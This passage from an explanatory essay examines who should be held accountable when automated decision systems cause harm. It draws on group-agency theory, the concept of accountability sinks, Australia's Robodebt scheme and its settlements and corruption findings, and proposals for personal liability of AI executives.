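The lender, its vendor and the vendor's suppliers do not together form a group agent, because they share no procedure for making judgements or decisions. So under Pettit's theory, customers may be able to blame a company for its own part, but they have no single agent to blame for what the whole chain did.

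### Companies and machines

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organisations with AI systems. Both can pursue goals without being human, and both can do harm for which no person seems responsible. Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, proposed that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself a moral agent or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability for it.

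A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the first option is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills a responsibility gap only if there are separate grounds for holding that group responsible. If the vendor signs a contract to pay for all wrongful cuts, customers know who must compensate them. But signing cannot make the vendor blameworthy, just as it could not make the head of lending negligent.

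Courts sometimes let people sue a thing without assuming that it can make judgments. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar status for AI agents that earn their own money and have no identifiable owner. The lender's customers do not need this remedy, because the credit model earns no money of its own and the lender has a registered address and a bank account.

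### Objections to blaming a company

Critics often point out that a company cannot feel blame. Sparrow excluded machines from blame because they cannot suffer, and the same reasoning seems to exclude companies. Raimo Tuomela accepts that groups lack the felt mental states of their members but still regards some groups as morally responsible for what they intentionally do. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have states that work as guilt does. In their view, it can recognise that it did wrong, let that recognition govern its later decisions, and make amends.

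That reply works if the point of blame is to get the wrongdoer to admit the wrong and change. It will not satisfy a customer who wants someone to feel bad about what happened to her. But a lender that restores her limit and permanently fixes the feed does more for her than a manager who feels terrible and changes nothing.

A second objection is that fines fall on the wrong people. Suppose the lender pays £100 to each of the 12,000 customers, or £1.2 million in total, and recovers it by charging each of its million customers an extra £1.20. The victims have paid a little of their own compensation. Shareholders have less to complain about, since they took the profits and knew that companies sometimes lose money. When a government agency pays, the cost falls on taxpayers, who cannot avoid it by selling shares or moving to another lender.

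Fines may also fail to deter, a problem John Coffee described in his 1981 article *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. Suppose the lender saves £800,000 a year by not monitoring the system at weekends, and a regulator catches it one year in ten. The fine would have to exceed £8 million for the lender to expect to lose money, but a lender with assets of £5 million cannot pay that much.

The third objection is that holding the company accountable lets individuals escape accountability. An executive who approved a dangerous system loses nothing when the company pays the fine, and may welcome the end of the case. Pettit did not intend a company's responsibility to replace that of its members, but a forum may not pursue both.

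### Accountability sinks

A company can also accept responsibility in principle and still leave people no way to challenge its decisions. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls one cause of this an accountability sink, an arrangement in which a decision comes from a rule or system and the people affected cannot reach anyone able to change it. In one of his examples, 440 squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers, and staff of the airline KLM, following government instructions, put them through a shredder. The staff had no authority to make an exception, and whoever had written the rule was not there to see its result.

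Davies argues that a person can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they have the power to change it. In an accountability sink, complaints reach nobody who has any control, which makes it nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

In Australia's system for allocating home care to older people, a professional assesses the applicant but cannot replace the software's decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even if it seems clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the system, published on 26 October 2026. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman did not test how well the algorithm judges people's needs, so his report does not show how often it is wrong. He recommended changing the law to let assessors substitute their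 own decision where appropriate.

Naming a person does not remove an accountability sink, in which customers cannot reach anyone with the power to change a decision. If a lender tells customers to write to its head of lending but gives her no power to reverse a cut to their credit limit, she can only apologise. If it lets ordinary support staff restore the limit for a month while someone investigates, most customers will not need to contact her.

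### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe test of organisational accountability, because the government eventually paid a great deal. From 2015 to 2019 it used automated income data from the tax office to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients. The system often averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights, but entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

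Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights and received A$500 in each. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the averaging made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If someone earning A$1,000 qualified for nothing, the system would calculate a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owed nothing. The department expected people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

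According to Jones's critical opinion piece *Fearful and forceless*, the robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide.

The scheme had some features of an accountability sink. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because such rulings were not public, it could lose a case without having to change the system. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when the government was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

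### What the government paid

The government refunded or cancelled the debts and settled a class action. In the first settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, it agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains. Evidence from a later Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, helped the claimants reopen the case. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

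On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP reported that about 125,000 people would share it before the end of the year, an average of A$3,800 each. Information Age puts total compensation at A$587 million. It cites the claimants' lawyers as saying the total is more than A$2.4 billion when refunds and cancelled debts are included.

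Only an organisation could have paid on this scale. But the A$587 million is public money, about A$20 for every Australian, including the victims. When the government agreed to the second settlement, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, blamed the harm on the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". The judge who approved the settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and referred to ministerial incompetence, but a settlement does not establish which officials, if any, committed misfeasance.

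### What happened to the people in charge

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, said more about individuals in its July 2023 report. It found that Scott Morrison, social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal to Cabinet was misleading and stayed silent.

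In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could penalise only those who still worked in the public service.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the Commission declined to investigate in 2024, partly because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* describes how an inspector then found that the commissioner had not fully removed himself from that decision. The Commission appointed someone independent to reconsider it.

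The investigation finally began in April 2025 and ended in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it held the departments responsible for Morrison's failure to notice that the advice he received was misleading.

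It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. Compelling people to answer may therefore reveal more but make it harder to punish them for what they admit. That trade-off can be sensible when the public mainly needs an explanation, but it is hard on those who want a conviction. Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 without warning, called the decision "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

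Both corruption findings concern false accounts of the scheme rather than the wrongful debts it raised. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) allows that colleagues may have persuaded Withnell that the scheme needed no new legislation, and that the circumstances may lessen his moral culpability. He could have been honestly mistaken about the law and still be to blame for misleading the people who had to check the scheme. An official's duty to tell the truth is much easier to enforce than a duty to prevent every wrongful debt, because telling the truth depends mainly on the official.

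Payment also did not guarantee that the organisation would learn. The anti-corruption body made no recommendations because the government had already improved its budget process and its dealings with the Ombudsman. But in a 2026 report on home care, the Ombudsman concluded that the department running that system had not carried out the Royal Commission's transparency recommendations, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting.

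### Responsibility shared by everyone involved

Some philosophers think that looking for a person or organisation to blame misses part of the problem. Iris Marion Young wrote about clothes made in sweatshops, where brands, factory owners, governments and shoppers all help to maintain an unjust arrangement that none of them controls. In her social connection model, everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change the arrangement, and how much each person must do depends on their position and power. This responsibility is mostly about future change, and it supplements liability instead of replacing it.

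*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies this to AI. Buddeberg points to the poorly paid workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI systems in conditions like those in Young's sweatshops. She also draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them, and making sure that someone has the task of solving them. This last duty resembles second-order responsibility, but it falls on everyone instead of one programme chair.

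At the lender, this gives the analyst a reason to report that 72 seconds per case is too little, and the vendor's engineers a reason to warn about absurd values before anyone asks. Young assigns some responsibility even to victims, because they know the injustice best and have the strongest motive to end it. Robodebt's victims did help to end the scheme by publicising their cases and going to court, though assigning responsibility to victims may sound harsh.

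Shared responsibility is much less useful to a customer on the Monday after the cuts. She needs somebody to restore her credit, and if that duty belongs to everybody, she has no particular person to ring. The idea is more useful for explaining why people should speak up before a failure than for deciding what happens after one.

### The White House Accord and personal liability

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which places duties on the companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The board committee could become a forum in Bovens's sense if it questions executives and can remove them, but the accord is voluntary, so the public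 has to trust the companies to apply it to themselves.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that holding the organisation accountable is not enough. He co-founded a hair supplement company, and says that being personally legally responsible for the products' safety kept him awake and made him look for risks not on any checklist. He wants consequences for AI executives who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

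His proposal fits the usual conditions for blame fairly well, because an executive knows about each act on his list and can avoid it. His evidence is weaker, since one founder's memory of losing sleep cannot show that liability makes products safer. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, and a company's investors could lose less money if its executives were liable than if the company were.

### Dividing the burden

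The company and the named person are better suited to different jobs. A company can pay 12,000 customers but cannot sit in front of a committee, and a manager can answer questions but could never afford the compensation. At the lender, the division might look like this:

| What customers are owed | Who owes it | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Restored limits and compensation | The lender | No |
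| A truthful explanation | The head of lending | No |
| A penalty for neglecting a defined duty | Whoever held the duty | Yes |
| Repairs to the system | The lender, with a named person to report on progress | No |

The defined duties should be things the head of lending can do, such as keeping someone on watch at weekends, having updates tested, suspending the system when it goes wrong, and telling the regulator the truth. The Senior Managers Regime and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already define some people's duties in a similar way. Compensation without fault means customers need not wait while lawyers argue about the feed. It also gives the lender a reason to spend money on prevention, at least if it expects to pay for most of the harm it does.

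Dividing duties this way would have helped with Robodebt if someone had been responsible for getting clear legal advice before the scheme began and showing it to Cabinet. If that person had then said another department was dealing with it, they would have been admitting that they had failed in their duty. But a minister who wants savings can put pressure on a named official or replace her with someone more compliant. The people who set the budget and appoint the named official therefore need duties of their own, or she will take the blame for decisions made above her.

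The division would get bereaved customers their money and an explanation, but it does not close the culpability gap that the funeral rule can leave. It also works only if the company is solvent and within reach of a court. If the lender collapses, or a small foreign vendor with no assets caused the harm, the customers may get little more than an apology. No payment can repair the worst effects of Robodebt for the families of those who died.

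None of it starts until somebody notices the harm, either. A customer whose limit falls from £3,000 to £2,900 may never notice, or may assume the lender had a good reason. To reach her, the lender has to search its records for people it has wronged and write to them before they complain. This should also be one of the head of lending's defined duties, although the evidence she finds could cost her employer money and count against her.
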